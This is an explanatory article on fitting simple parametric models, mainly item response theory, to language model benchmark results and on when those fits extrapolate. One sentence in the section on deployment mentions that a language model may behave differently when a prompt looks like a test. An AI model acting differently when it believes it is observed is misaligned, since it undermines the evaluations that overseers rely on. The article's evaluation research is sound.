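# Simple parametric models of language model behaviour and when they extrapolate

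## What a behavioural model is and what it can be asked to predict

A behavioural model of a language model is an equation with a few adjustable numbers. It takes features of the situation, such as the difficulty of a question, the computing power spent on training or the number of other agents who disagree, and gives the probability that the language model will respond in a particular way. It does not include the language model's internals. Researchers took most of these equations from older fields, chiefly educational testing, the economics of choice and statistical physics. They use them to summarise responses they have collected, and often also to predict new ones. Prediction is much more demanding, and a close fit to the collected responses does not by itself justify it.

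### Language models and why evaluators compress their answers

A language model is a program that continues text. Given some text, it computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example "The capital of Germany is", after which the model should give the highest probability to "Berlin", a much lower one to "Bonn" and an even lower one to "Paris". The program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) summarises this process by defining a language model as a function that assigns to every prompt (the input text) a probability distribution over finite strings of tokens, with each call returning one string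 drawn from that distribution. Two calls with the same prompt can therefore return different answers.

An evaluator therefore cannot directly observe the probability that a language model will solve a problem. A single attempt shows only a success or a failure, and it takes many attempts, or many similar problems, to tell a probability of 0.7 from one of 0.5. This is one reason tests are long, which makes them expensive. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, note that developers now report scores on 40 or more benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) when they release a language model, after running the same benchmarks many times on intermediate versions. This testing can cost thousands of dollars and take several days. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, add that a single question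 may now require running code or holding a conversation of several turns, and that computing power used for tests is unavailable for training.

If a few numbers largely determine all the answers, the evaluator can estimate those numbers from a small part of the test and calculate the rest. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) fitted ability scores to the responses of 192 language models on 5,255 safety questions. It found that roughly ten questions, each chosen based on the answers so far, recover the full score on several benchmarks at 97–99% lower cost.

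Zeng and Papailiopoulos asked how many numbers are needed to describe a language model's performance on benchmarks of all kinds. They collected public scores of 84 language models on 133 benchmarks, a table with 77% of its cells empty, and concluded that two numbers per language model account for most of the differences in scores: one for general capability and one for its relative strength in some domains over others. In every gap-free portion of the table they examined, two factors explain over 90% of the variation, but those portions are small (the widest covers thirteen benchmarks but only six language models), so this is weaker support than it sounds. The stronger evidence is that when they hid scores and predicted them, the error was lowest with two factors and rose with more.

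Evaluators also want behavioural models because average scores are a poor basis for comparing language models or predicting their answers to particular questions. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, point out that DeepSeek-R1's 79.8% on a mathematics competition does not show whether it will solve a particular problem from that competition, even one known to be very easy. A score of 70% on one collection of logic questions also does not show more capability than 50% on another, since the second collection may be harder. A behavioural model that separates the strength of the language model from the difficulty of the questions could in principle put both results on one scale. A developer forecasting the results of a proposed training run a hundred times larger than any before has no responses to average, and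 needs some kind of equation to extrapolate from smaller runs.

### Functional form, parameters and likelihood

Building a behavioural model takes two steps. The researcher first chooses a functional form, which is the shape of the equation: a straight line, an S-shaped curve, a power law. She then estimates the parameters, the adjustable numbers that the form leaves open. (Engineers also use "parameters" for the billions of internal numbers that training sets inside a language model. Those are its weights, and they are a different thing.)

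In *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025), the economist Annie Liang describes fitting a model as a search within a restricted set of rules. Her example predicts what sure payment a person would accept in place of a lottery ticket, using one parameter, α, for the person's attitude to risk. Each value of α gives one rule, and fitting means finding the value whose predictions have the smallest error. A neural network has a far larger set of possible rules and could approximate nearly any pattern, but the result would be hard to interpret. If people misjudge probabilities, no value of α can correct this in the one-parameter model, because its functional form excludes that possibility.

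*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reports that, in the best case, just three features of a word explain 98% of the variance in the probabilities that several families of language models assign to words. The features are how common the word is, how often it follows the few words before it, and how close its meaning is to the context.

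The usual standard for choosing a parameter value is its likelihood, which is the probability that the behavioural model with that value gives to the observed data. Suppose a language model answers ten questions and gets seven right. The simplest behavioural model gives it the same probability p of success on every question, so the likelihood of p is p⁷(1−p)³. This is 0.00098 for p = 0.5, 0.00222 for p = 0.7 and 0.00048 for p = 0.9. Maximum-likelihood fitting selects the value with the highest likelihood, here 0.7. That does not mean p is probably 0.7. The data are only about 2.3 times as likely under 0.7 as under 0.5, so ten answers do little to distinguish the two values.

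With thousands of answers these products become extremely small, so researchers take logarithms and report the negative log-likelihood per answer, where lower is better. In the example it is 0.61 for p = 0.7 and 0.69 for p = 0.5. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) uses this measure to compare three functional forms, with one, two and three parameters for each question, on school mathematics problems in eleven languages. For the English problems the values are 0.420, 0.383 and 0.381. These correspond to typical probabilities of 0.66, 0.68 and 0.68 for the actual outcomes, so the second parameter improves the fit a little and the third barely changes it. For Telugu the third parameter worsens the fit, from 0.236 to 0.244. This could not happen under pure maximum likelihood, because the fit could always ignore the extra parameter, but these fits also included prior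 assumptions about plausible parameter values, which can pull the result away from the data.

### The logistic function

A probability has to lie between 0 and 1, whereas a quantity such as ability minus difficulty can be any number. The logistic function converts the one into the other:

σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The logistic function gives 0.50 at x = 0, 0.88 at x = 2, and 0.12 at x = −2. Its graph is an S-shaped curve that flattens towards 0 on the left and 1 on the right.

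The logistic function can also be inverted to recover x from p. The odds of success are p/(1−p), and x is their natural logarithm, ln(p/(1−p)), called the log-odds. A probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 and log-odds of 1.39. Adding 1 to the log-odds always multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72, but the change in probability depends on the starting point. Equal changes in a fitted parameter can therefore differ greatly in how noticeable they are to a user. For example, a step from 0 to 1 in log-odds raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, while a step from 3 to 4 raises it from 0.95 to 0.98.

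Zeng and Papailiopoulos also convert benchmark scores to log-odds, because scores bunch up near the ceiling of easy tests and the floor of hard ones. On the log-odds scale, going from 90% to 99% is a step of 2.4, while going from 50% to 59% is a step of less than 0.4. They tried several other conversions with the same prediction method, and the median error was 4.63 points with log-odds and 4.66 when they replaced each score by its rank. The logistic form is convenient and has a long history, but results like this do not show that it is the true one.

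Most of the behavioural models that researchers fit to language models fall into four families, each with its own kind of parameter. In item response theory, the parameter is the language model's ability, measured on the same scale as the difficulty of the questions. In choice models, it is the utility of each option, and the differences in utility predict which option the language model picks. In mean-field models of groups, it is influence, the strength with which one agent adopts the opinion that most others hold. In scaling laws, it is the rate at which errors fall or scores rise with more computing power, data or attempts.

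### A ladder of four tests

The word "predict" covers at least four different achievements, which form a ladder of increasing difficulty.

1. Held-out prediction concerns data that the researcher left out of the fit but drew from the same source. She fits an ability score on 900 algebra questions and predicts the score on another 100 from the same set.
2. Extrapolation goes beyond the range of a variable that the fitted data cover. She fits a curve to language models trained with up to 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and predicts the score of one trained with 10²⁶.
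3. Transfer carries a fitted parameter over to a different kind of task or setting. She uses the algebra ability to predict how often the language model will find the bug in a program.
4. Prediction of deployment concerns real use. She uses the same ability to predict how often accountants will have to correct the tax returns they prepare with the language model.

Accurate predictions on a random split are weak evidence that a model will extrapolate, because the held-out points usually lie among the fitted ones. Suppose scores are 40%, 50% and 60% at 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ operations. A straight line against the logarithm of compute and a logistic curve both pass through all three points, but at 10²⁸ operations the line gives 100% and the curve 88%.

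The problem also occurs with real data. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compares eleven methods for predicting a full benchmark score from a few questions, using nineteen benchmarks. The predictions were much less accurate when the language models being predicted were stronger than those used for fitting, and few methods then beat a simple baseline. This matters because people most want predictions for new and stronger language models.

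Zeng and Papailiopoulos, who predict whole benchmark scores from other benchmark scores, report milder results. For 27 language models, using only data on earlier releases, their median error was 9.2 points when they knew one score of the new model and 4.8 when they knew five. Both medians are too low because they count the known scores as predictions with zero error. Comparing the 4.8 with the 4.6 they obtained on ordinary held-out scores therefore makes the predictions for new releases look better than they are.

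Extrapolation changes the amount of something while the kind of task stays the same, so a curve that holds over a hundredfold increase in compute might still fail to transfer to a different kind of task. Zhou and colleagues tested transfer directly with fifteen language models, mostly from 2024 and earlier. They had a language model grade each question on 18 demands, such as logical reasoning or specialist knowledge, and on how hard the answer is to guess. They trained a random forest (a flexible machine-learning method) to predict from these grades whether a given language model would answer correctly. They compared it with a predictor that used embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed from the words of the question. They measured both by AUROC, the probability that a predictor rates a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure; 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

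| What the predictor had not seen | Graded demands | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out questions | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 |

The two predictors perform almost equally on held-out questions. On new benchmarks, one still works reasonably well, while the other does slightly worse than a coin flip. The results in the first row give no indication of this difference.

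The method that predicts better on one rung can predict worse on another. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) compared economic models that have a few parameters with flexible algorithms at predicting how people value lotteries. When the methods were fitted and tested within the same group of subjects, the flexible algorithms were slightly better for most groups. They then fitted the methods to some groups and predicted others, dividing each error by the lowest error that any of the methods achieved when fitted to the new group itself. This ratio ran from 1.02 at the 5th percentile to 2.62 at the 95th for the leading economic model, and from 1.02 to 6.42 for a random forest.

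The advantage of the simple equations almost disappeared in a follow-up analysis limited to groups that had seen the same lotteries. This suggests that they helped with new lotteries rather than new people, so the results don't show that simple equations extrapolate better in general. The results are also about humans, and the predictor that held up best in the work of Zhou and colleagues was a random forest, whose advantage came from well-chosen features rather than a simple functional form.

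In deployment, users choose the tasks, rephrase prompts that fail, try again, and give up on uses that never work. They care about outcomes that no answer key contains, such as an accepted tax return. A language model may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, so *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* treats it as an open question whether the responses behind any benchmark score reflect ordinary behaviour. An ability score could transfer well from one set of test questions to another without accounting for any of these differences.

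### What to ask of a fit

A good figure for fit means little without a baseline, which is the prediction one could make with no behavioural model at all, or with a much cruder one. For a missing benchmark score, the natural baseline is the average of the other language models on that benchmark. Liang describes a measure called completeness that builds the baseline in:

completeness = (baseline error − model error) / (baseline error − best achievable error)

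If the baseline's error is 20 points, the behavioural model's is 8, and the best possible predictor's is 5, the behavioural model removes 12 of the 15 points of error that could be removed, so its completeness is 12/15, or 0.8. The best achievable error is generally not zero. For example, if a language model solves a problem with probability 0.7, no predictor can identify in advance which attempts will fail.

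A high R², the share of variation that a fitted curve explains, can be badly misleading. *The Geometry of Language Model Logits* (2026) ranked the raw scores that language models give to candidate next tokens and fitted a simple curve to them, with an R² of about 0.99. Random numbers sorted in the same way gave an R² as high or higher, because almost anything looks smooth once it is sorted. The paper rightly does not treat the fit as evidence of anything the language models have learned.

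The second comes from *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026), which fitted a power law to the errors of small language models trained on eight amounts of text. For one model, R² was 0.965, but a criterion that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better, was 71.9 for the power law and 58.5 for a simpler curve. The paper also left out one amount of text at a time and predicted its result. In the analyses it reports, at most two of the eight results fell within two standard deviations. These criteria were written down before the results were examined, which is why the failure is visible.

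Baselines can also be stronger than expected. Zhang and colleagues found that choosing questions at random and fitting an ordinary regression outperformed most of the published methods for selecting questions. A baseline's usefulness also depends on what it is used to predict. Average accuracy is some help in choosing between two language models, but Zhou and colleagues observe that it has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 for individual questions, since it gives every question the same chance of a correct answer.

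Besides the baseline, a reader should check what varied in the data and what stayed fixed. A study that varied only the questions gives little evidence about other prompt wordings, and one that used a single group size gives little evidence about larger groups. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) sensibly requires that a fitted characteristic describe the language model and not the experimental design, so measuring it again at different points should give the same value within the uncertainty.

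Minor-seeming test conditions can affect a score as much as the thing under study. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that repeated runs of the same test can differ by 1 to 3 points through random sampling alone, and that changing the testing software can move a score by more than 5 points. Their median error of 4.6 points is about as large as that software effect, and both the software and the prompts varied across the public scores they used.

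## Ability and difficulty: item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of behavioural models that psychologists developed to score exams. It gives each test taker a number for ability and each item (a question or task) a number for difficulty, and computes the probability of a correct answer from the two.

### The equations

The simplest version is the one-parameter model, also called the Rasch model after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, who published it in 1960. A language model with ability θ answers an item of difficulty b correctly with probability

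P(correct) = σ(θ − b)

where σ is the logistic function. If ability equals difficulty, the probability is 0.5. A language model with θ = 1 has a probability of 0.73 on an item with b = 0 and 0.27 on an item with b = 2. Since only the difference θ − b enters the equation, one extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every item, easy or hard. The stronger of two language models therefore has the higher probability everywhere, which is a strong assumption.

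Items also differ in how sharply they separate strong test takers from weak ones. The two-parameter model adds a discrimination a for each item:

P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b))

With b = 0 and a = 1, language models with θ = 1 and θ = −1 succeed with probabilities 0.73 and 0.27. With a = 2, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12, so a single answer is much better evidence of which model gave it. A badly worded question that strong language models miss about as often as weak ones gets an a near zero.

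On a multiple-choice question even a very weak language model is sometimes right by luck. The three-parameter model adds a guessing floor c:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c)σ(a(θ − b))

With four options and c = 0.25, the probability of 0.27 above becomes 0.45. The psychometrician Frederic Lord used this version in 1968 to analyse the verbal part of the SAT, the American college admission test. The floor c is hard to determine because only answers from language models far too weak for an item help estimate it.

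One ability may also be too few. In a multidimensional model, each language model has several abilities, and each item has a weight, or loading, for each ability. With two abilities θ₁ and θ₂ and loadings k₁ and k₂, the probability of a correct answer is σ(a(k₁θ₁ + k₂θ₂ − b)). Suppose a language model is good at mathematics (θ₁ = 1) and poor at reading (θ₂ = −1). On an item with a = 1, b = 0 and loadings of 0.8 for mathematics and 0.2 for reading, its probability is 0.65. With the loadings swapped, it is 0.35. If the language model had only a single ability, its probability would be the same on both items, because they have the same a and b.

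In *Beyond Scores*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) estimated 35 mathematical abilities for each of 41 language models. A language model labelled the abilities that each item requires, and experts checked a sample of the labels. A neural network then used the abilities to predict the probability of a correct answer, constrained so that more of an ability could never lower that probability. On unseen items, AUROC was 0.80 to 0.89 within a benchmark and 0.77 to 0.86 across mathematics benchmarks. The estimates of individual abilities are less well supported than these predictions. Only 19 of the 35 abilities had more than ten items in all three benchmarks, and for 14 of those 19 the estimates from every pair of benchmarks correlated above 0.5.

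### Calibrating the items

None of these parameters can be observed, so researchers estimate them from a matrix with one row per language model and one column per item. Each cell holds 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Estimating the items' parameters from this matrix is called item calibration.

The abilities would be easy to estimate if the items' parameters were known, and vice versa. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, therefore alternate between them. They start with rough values, hold the items fixed and find the ability that best fits each row. Then they hold the abilities fixed, find the a and b that best fit each column, and repeat until the values settle. Estimating a new language model's ability later takes only the first of these steps, using the model's answers to some calibrated items and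 keeping those items' parameters fixed.

The matrix cannot settle the scale on which all this happens. Take θ = 1, b = 0 and a = 2, so that a(θ − b) = 2 and the probability is 0.88. Now multiply every ability and difficulty by 10, add 50 to each, and divide every discrimination by 10. The new values are θ = 60, b = 50 and a = 0.2, and a(θ − b) is still 2. Every predicted probability stays the same, so no amount of data could favour one set of numbers over the other. In other words, the origin and unit of θ are not identifiable, and researchers fix them by convention, often by giving the abilities a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. (In the one-parameter model, a = 1 already fixes the unit, and only the origin is open.)

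An ability of 1.2 therefore has meaning only relative to the language models or items that anchor the scale. Abilities from two separate fits are comparable only if the fits share some items or language models. Discrimination values also depend on notation. Takayama and Shimizu follow an old convention that puts a constant of 1.702 in front of a, so the same curve has a smaller discrimination in their work than in most of the studies below.

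School examinations have thousands of pupils and perhaps a few dozen items, whereas benchmarks often have thousands of items and at most a few hundred language models. This makes calibration less precise, because its precision depends mainly on the number of test takers. As Takayama and Shimizu note, asking the same language model again reduces the noise in its results but does not add a test taker. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, cites a warning that 30 test takers are too few to recover item parameters well. If every language model solves an item, or none does, the likelihood keeps rising as b goes towards minus or plus infinity respectively, so researchers either drop the item or add a prior that keeps b within a plausible range.

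### Choosing the next item

Once the items have parameters, some of them are much more useful than others for measuring a particular language model. Fisher information expresses how useful. For the two-parameter model it is

I = a²p(1 − p)

where p is the predicted probability of success. The product p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, so for a given a the best item is one that the language model has an even chance of solving. For θ = 1 and a = 1, the information is 0.25 at b = 1, 0.20 at b = 0 or b = 2, and only 0.02 at b = 5. Discrimination can outweigh a good match: an item with a = 2 and b = 0 carries 0.42.

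Information adds up over items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one over the square root of the total. Twenty-five items with information 0.25 each give a total of 6.25 and a standard error of 0.4. Halving that error to 0.2 takes a hundred such items in total.

An adaptive test starts from a rough guess of θ, picks the unused item with the most information at that value, records the answer, re-estimates θ and picks again. A correct answer generally leads to a harder item and a wrong answer to an easier one.

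Bulut replayed such tests on the results of coding agents, which are language models equipped with software tools. The benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. After 25 random tasks, the share of tasks solved differed from an agent's full-benchmark score by 7.0 percentage points on average. Using the tasks' known difficulties to fit an ability to the same 25 results, and computing the score from that ability, reduced the error to 4.8 points. Choosing the 25 tasks adaptively reduced it further to 3.2, so more than half of the total improvement came from using the known difficulties.

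Careful item selection helps less when a benchmark has few informative items. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted a two-parameter model to the results of 134 agents from 2023 to 2025 on the same benchmark. The total information was 278 for a median agent and 118 for one in the top ten. The top ten agents all solved the same 285 of the 500 tasks and all failed the same 51, so only the remaining 164 help rank them. The other 336 tasks had a higher average discrimination, 2.52 against 1.82, because they separate weak agents from strong ones well. High discrimination a is therefore a reason to use an item only if its difficulty b is near the abilities being compared.

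### From school examinations to tinyBenchmarks

Examiners have used these methods for decades in the SAT and the GRE, the American admission test for graduate school. Lord worked out much of the theory of adaptive testing, which he called tailored testing, in 1968. Lalor, Wu and Yu first applied item response theory to language-processing programs in 2016.

The method later became popular as a way to save money. In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) collected the answers of 395 language models to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, and calibrated the items on three quarters of the models. They then grouped items with similar parameters into 100 clusters and kept the most central item of each. A new language model answers only these 100 items. Its fitted abilities give a probability of a correct answer on each of the other 13,900 or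 so, and the estimated score combines the answers with these probabilities, giving the 100 real answers extra weight in case the equation is wrong.

The average error was about 2 points, even when the tested language models were the newest quarter of the collection. These results date from early 2024, and the language models are now obsolete. Maia Polo and colleagues expected a rapid rise in capability to cause problems and advised recalibrating regularly on newer language models. In the later comparison by Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, predictions did get worse for stronger language models.

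### WILD: from a few items to 112 other tasks

*tinyBenchmarks* predicts a model's results on held-out items from its results on other items in the same benchmark. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's answers to a few items from some tasks also predict its scores on other tasks. They ran 65 language models on all 109,564 items of their Wide-scale Item Level Dataset (WILD), which contains 163 tasks from 27 benchmarks, including mathematics, law, medicine, reading comprehension and short programs.

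Their behavioural model has three abilities. One is general and has the same loading on every item, while the loadings on the other two vary between items. They chose three because a single factor accounted for almost 70% of the variation in the answers, and at most three factors stood out from what random data would produce. The fitting procedure also pulls the behavioural model towards using the general ability alone, which makes the estimates steadier when a language model has answered only a few items.

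In each of 20 rounds, Krumdick and colleagues randomly split 65 language models into 55 for calibration and 10 for testing. They also randomly split the 128 tasks they used for scoring into 16 that supplied items and 112 held-out tasks. For each test model, the procedure picked items one at a time from the 16 tasks. It used a multidimensional criterion related to Fisher information, which favours the item expected to most reduce the uncertainty of the predictions. After 16 items in total, the predicted scores on the held-out tasks were off by less than 7 percentage points on average, and after 128 items by less than 6.

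This result is better than it sounds, because each held-out score is based on only 128 items. If a language model's true success rate on a task is 70%, its measured score will differ from that by about 3 points on average through chance alone, and no predictor can avoid that part of the error.

After 16 items, a two-parameter model with a single ability did about as well as the three-ability model, but after 128 items the three-ability model had lower error on every task. An ordinary regression, trained separately for each target task, was less accurate than the three-ability model at most test lengths but more accurate at 1,024 items when both used a fixed set of items. Selecting items adaptively worked better than choosing them at random, spreading them evenly over the tasks or using the cluster method of *tinyBenchmarks*. From about 64 items on, the even spread and the cluster method did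 about as well as random choice.

The savings are larger when the procedure accounts for each item's price. For GPT-4o, an average item from one table-reading task costs 60 times as much as a question on world religions. When Krumdick and colleagues divided each item's information by its expected number of tokens, the number of tokens needed to reach a 7-point error fell from 141,000 to 22,000. Choosing only the cheapest items worked badly because many of them carry little information.

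The held-out tasks were new only in that the procedure lacked the 10 test models' answers to them. The 55 calibration models had answered every item, so the procedure already had each item's difficulty, discrimination and loadings. A random draw can also put high-school biology among the 16 tasks and college biology among the 112. The language models overlapped too, since 17 of the 65 belong to the Qwen family and a random split spreads them over both sides. The study is good evidence that an ability transfers between short, familiar tasks for language models like those in the calibration set. It does not test a task that no language model has tried, or a language model much stronger than the rest.

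The items are mostly short and have clear correct answers, so the result does not cover long projects, extended conversations or complex use of tools. Answers are scored only as right or wrong. The main analysis leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and now dominate the field. A check with one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 16 tasks found no significant loss of accuracy, but one model is weak evidence about reasoning models in general.

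### Splitting an agent's ability in two

Long tasks with tools are the province of agents, and there the test taker itself has two parts. An agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the surrounding program that supplies instructions and tools, runs commands and decides when to retry. A score on a leaderboard belongs to the pair. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, gave each part its own ability and added the two:

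P(success) = σ(θ_model + θ_scaffold − b)

In their fitted values, Claude Opus 4.5 has an ability of 2.61. Tasks in GSO, a hard benchmark of making software run faster, have an average difficulty of 2.91, leaving out those that no agent solved. The scaffold mini-SWE-agent has an ability of −0.46, which gives the pair a 32% chance of solving a task of that average difficulty. With OpenHands CodeAct 2.1, at 0.55, the chance is 56%. The equation can make predictions for a pair that nobody has run, as long as the model and the scaffold each appear somewhere in the data. It also links leaderboards that have few agents in common, because the same language models and scaffolds appear on several of them.

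Ge and colleagues tested the method on unseen combinations and then on unseen tasks. For an unseen task, they also had to predict the difficulty, b. A language model graded each task on features such as the specialist knowledge required and the complexity of the reference solution, and a linear regression converted the grades into b. Some versions also used an embedding of the task. The table gives AUROC for the best version in each test. The upper bound comes from an ordinary one-parameter fit (or, for new benchmarks, the two-part model) that included the answers being predicted.

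| What the fit had not seen | Baseline | Prediction | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| New combinations, SWE-bench Verified | 0.852 | 0.930 | 0.949 |
| New combinations, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.839 | 0.923 | 0.935 |
| New tasks, SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| New benchmark, SWE-bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.913 |
| New benchmark, GSO | 0.637 | 0.743 | 0.912 |

The last two rows test predictions on tasks without any calibration, which the WILD study does not do, and accuracy is much lower. An agent's ability is still useful there, but difficulty guessed from a task's description and solution is a poor substitute for difficulty estimated from answers.

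The excellent results in the first two rows are measured against a weak baseline, which predicts each task's average success rate and ignores which language model is used. Bulut used a stronger baseline, the average score of the same language model in other scaffolds. For unseen combinations on SWE-bench Verified, the two-part model's error was 7.4 points and this baseline's was 7.2. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks in a computer terminal, the errors were 4.1 and 4.9. Knowing the scaffold improved the predicted score slightly on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and not at all on SWE-bench Verified. When only the language model or only the scaffold had appeared before, the errors rose to about 11 points on both benchmarks.

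Ge and colleagues tried other ways of combining the two abilities, but adding them gave an AUROC of 0.939 and taking the larger gave 0.937, so this comparison is only weak evidence that the abilities add. Bulut tested additivity more directly by giving each pair of language model and scaffold its own extra term. Purely additive ability failed the test on both benchmarks, though by a small margin. Among the SWE-bench Verified runs where language models and scaffolds overlap enough to separate their effects, the language model accounted for 81% of the variance in ability, the scaffold for 14% and the particular pair for 5%. These shares are based on ten language models and ten scaffolds, and the interval for the language model's share runs from 54% to 93%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has far more overlap, the shares were 88%, 8% and 4%.

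The overlap matters because without it the abilities of language models and scaffolds are not separately identifiable. If a language model and a scaffold appear only with each other, raising one's ability and lowering the other's by the same amount leaves every prediction unchanged. On the full SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, 93 of 111 language models appear with only one scaffold each. Bulut's fit to all the runs attributes 38% of the variance to scaffolds, but prior assumptions largely determine that figure.

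Liu and colleagues' results from the same leaderboard are less reassuring. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks depending on its scaffold, a range of 29.8 percentage points. In six of nine comparisons, the gap between two scaffolds differed significantly from one language model to another. Some of this is compatible with additive abilities, because the logistic curve turns the same difference in ability into a different number of percentage points depending on the starting score. But if abilities add, the better scaffold is better for every language model, and Liu and colleagues also found reversals. A scaffold from the company EPAM did better than another scaffold, Agentless, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and worse with GPT-4o. However, EPAM's three submissions with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks, so changes between versions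 of its scaffold may explain part of the reversal.

Newer results show how much such comparisons depend on whether gaps are measured in percentage points or log-odds. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three recent language models in the same three scaffolds. The gap between the best and the worst scaffold was 0.9 percentage points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. In log-odds, the choice of scaffold made a similar difference to Kimi K3 (0.57) and Inkling (0.72). This is because Kimi K3 scored between 96.0% and 97.7% and Inkling between 84.1% and 91.6%, and a percentage point is a larger change in log-odds closer to 100%.

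## When one ability score is not enough

An ability score predicts answers well only if the answers have a certain structure. The two-parameter model assumes that language models differ in a single ability and that more ability never lowers the chance of success on any item (monotonicity). It also assumes that answers to different items are independent once ability is known (local independence) and that an item's parameters stay the same whichever language models are tested (measurement invariance). A multidimensional model relaxes only the first assumption by allowing several abilities, and the analyst still has to choose how many (the dimensionality).

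### How many abilities

If language models differ in two abilities but the fitted model has only one, the fitted score is a mixture of both. Items of the same kind then correlate more strongly with each other than a single ability can explain. Suppose again that a language model has an ability of 1 in mathematics and −1 in reading, and that a test has equally many items of each kind, all with difficulty 0. Its single score will be about 0, which predicts a success rate of 50% on every item. The true rates are 73% in mathematics and 27% in reading. The predicted total is still right, so it doesn't reveal the error, but the same score gives a prediction 23 percentage points too high for a test of reading alone.

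Researchers count abilities with factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that reproduce the correlations between scores. One factor explains much of the variation in general capability. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 language models on ten common benchmarks, and a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance.

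A single ability score does not fully capture how language models differ on safety benchmarks. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, by two independent researchers and two at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), studied 192 language models using questions from eight benchmarks. "Ability" here means a tendency to give the response that the benchmark rewards, such as refusing a harmful request. The researchers fitted a two-parameter model to each benchmark separately, giving each language model eight abilities. They then ran a factor analysis on the abilities of the 134 language models with complete results. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three 77%. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

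HarmBench and SORRY-Bench reward refusing harmful requests, and language models' abilities on the two correlate at 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, and ability on it correlates with ability on the other two at about −0.7. A model that refuses more of everything scores higher on the first two and lower on the third, so these changes partly cancel in a plain average of the three. Estimates from 25 adaptively chosen items recovered the ranking on this average with a correlation of 0.79. Reversing the sign of the OR-Bench-Hard scores before averaging raised the correlation to 0.96.

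The third factor is less certain than the other two. In a direct fit to the individual answers, adding a second dimension improved the log-likelihood of held-out language models by 14,718, a third by 6,794 and a fourth by 2,286, but a criterion that penalises extra parameters preferred two dimensions. The paper treats "at least two" as the robust conclusion. It calls the factors' names "summaries of loading patterns", meaning that they describe which benchmarks go together and are not established traits. For example, the truthfulness factor combines TruthfulQA, a test of resisting common falsehoods, with Do-Not-Answer, a test of refusing harmful requests, so a high score on it doesn't establish that a language model is honest.

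The researchers also built a fixed test of 25 items for each factor. Together the three tests use under 2% of the questions. For language models left out of the calibration, the tests' rankings correlated with the full rankings at 0.94, 0.83 and 0.89. Random sets of the same size did nearly as well on two of the three, with correlations of 0.90, 0.67 and 0.87. On three of the eight individual benchmarks, ten adaptive items had 18–34% lower error than ten random ones, but with 50 items, random choice did as well or better on five of the eight. Much of the saving comes from redundancy in the benchmarks, so random sampling can benefit from it too.

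These results are all predictions of held-out data within one collection of language models and questions. The paper warns that a short test can be no better than the benchmark it reproduces, which may be a poor guide to safety in real use. It also warns that the chosen items may reveal less about future models.

An ability score predicts how often a language model passes much better than it predicts which items it passes. Among the 134 language models, 41 pairs were so close in ability that a 40-item test could not separate them on any benchmark, yet these pairs disagreed on a median of 1,052 items, about 21% of the total. This is compatible with the behavioural model, because two language models that each pass every item with probability 0.9 will disagree on 18% of items by chance.

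### Items that stronger models fail

Monotonicity fails when stronger language models do worse on an item than weaker ones, which appears in the fit as negative discrimination. The simplest cause is a wrong answer key. If an item has discrimination a = −1 and difficulty b = 0, a language model with ability θ = 2 passes with probability 0.12 and one with θ = −2 passes with probability 0.88. A fit that allows only positive discrimination can do no better than predict the same probability for both.

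In *JE-IRT*, Yao, Jarvis and colleagues (2025) fitted the two-parameter model to 112 language models and 3,000 questions from ten benchmarks, allowing discrimination to be positive or negative. Many questions had a discrimination of zero or below. For 42.5% of the questions, the fitted curve predicted that nearly all language models would succeed or nearly all would fail, but actual answers were unanimous on only 2.7%. Stronger language models also regularly missed questions that weaker ones solved. Yao and colleagues conclude that there is no meaningful overall order of ability.

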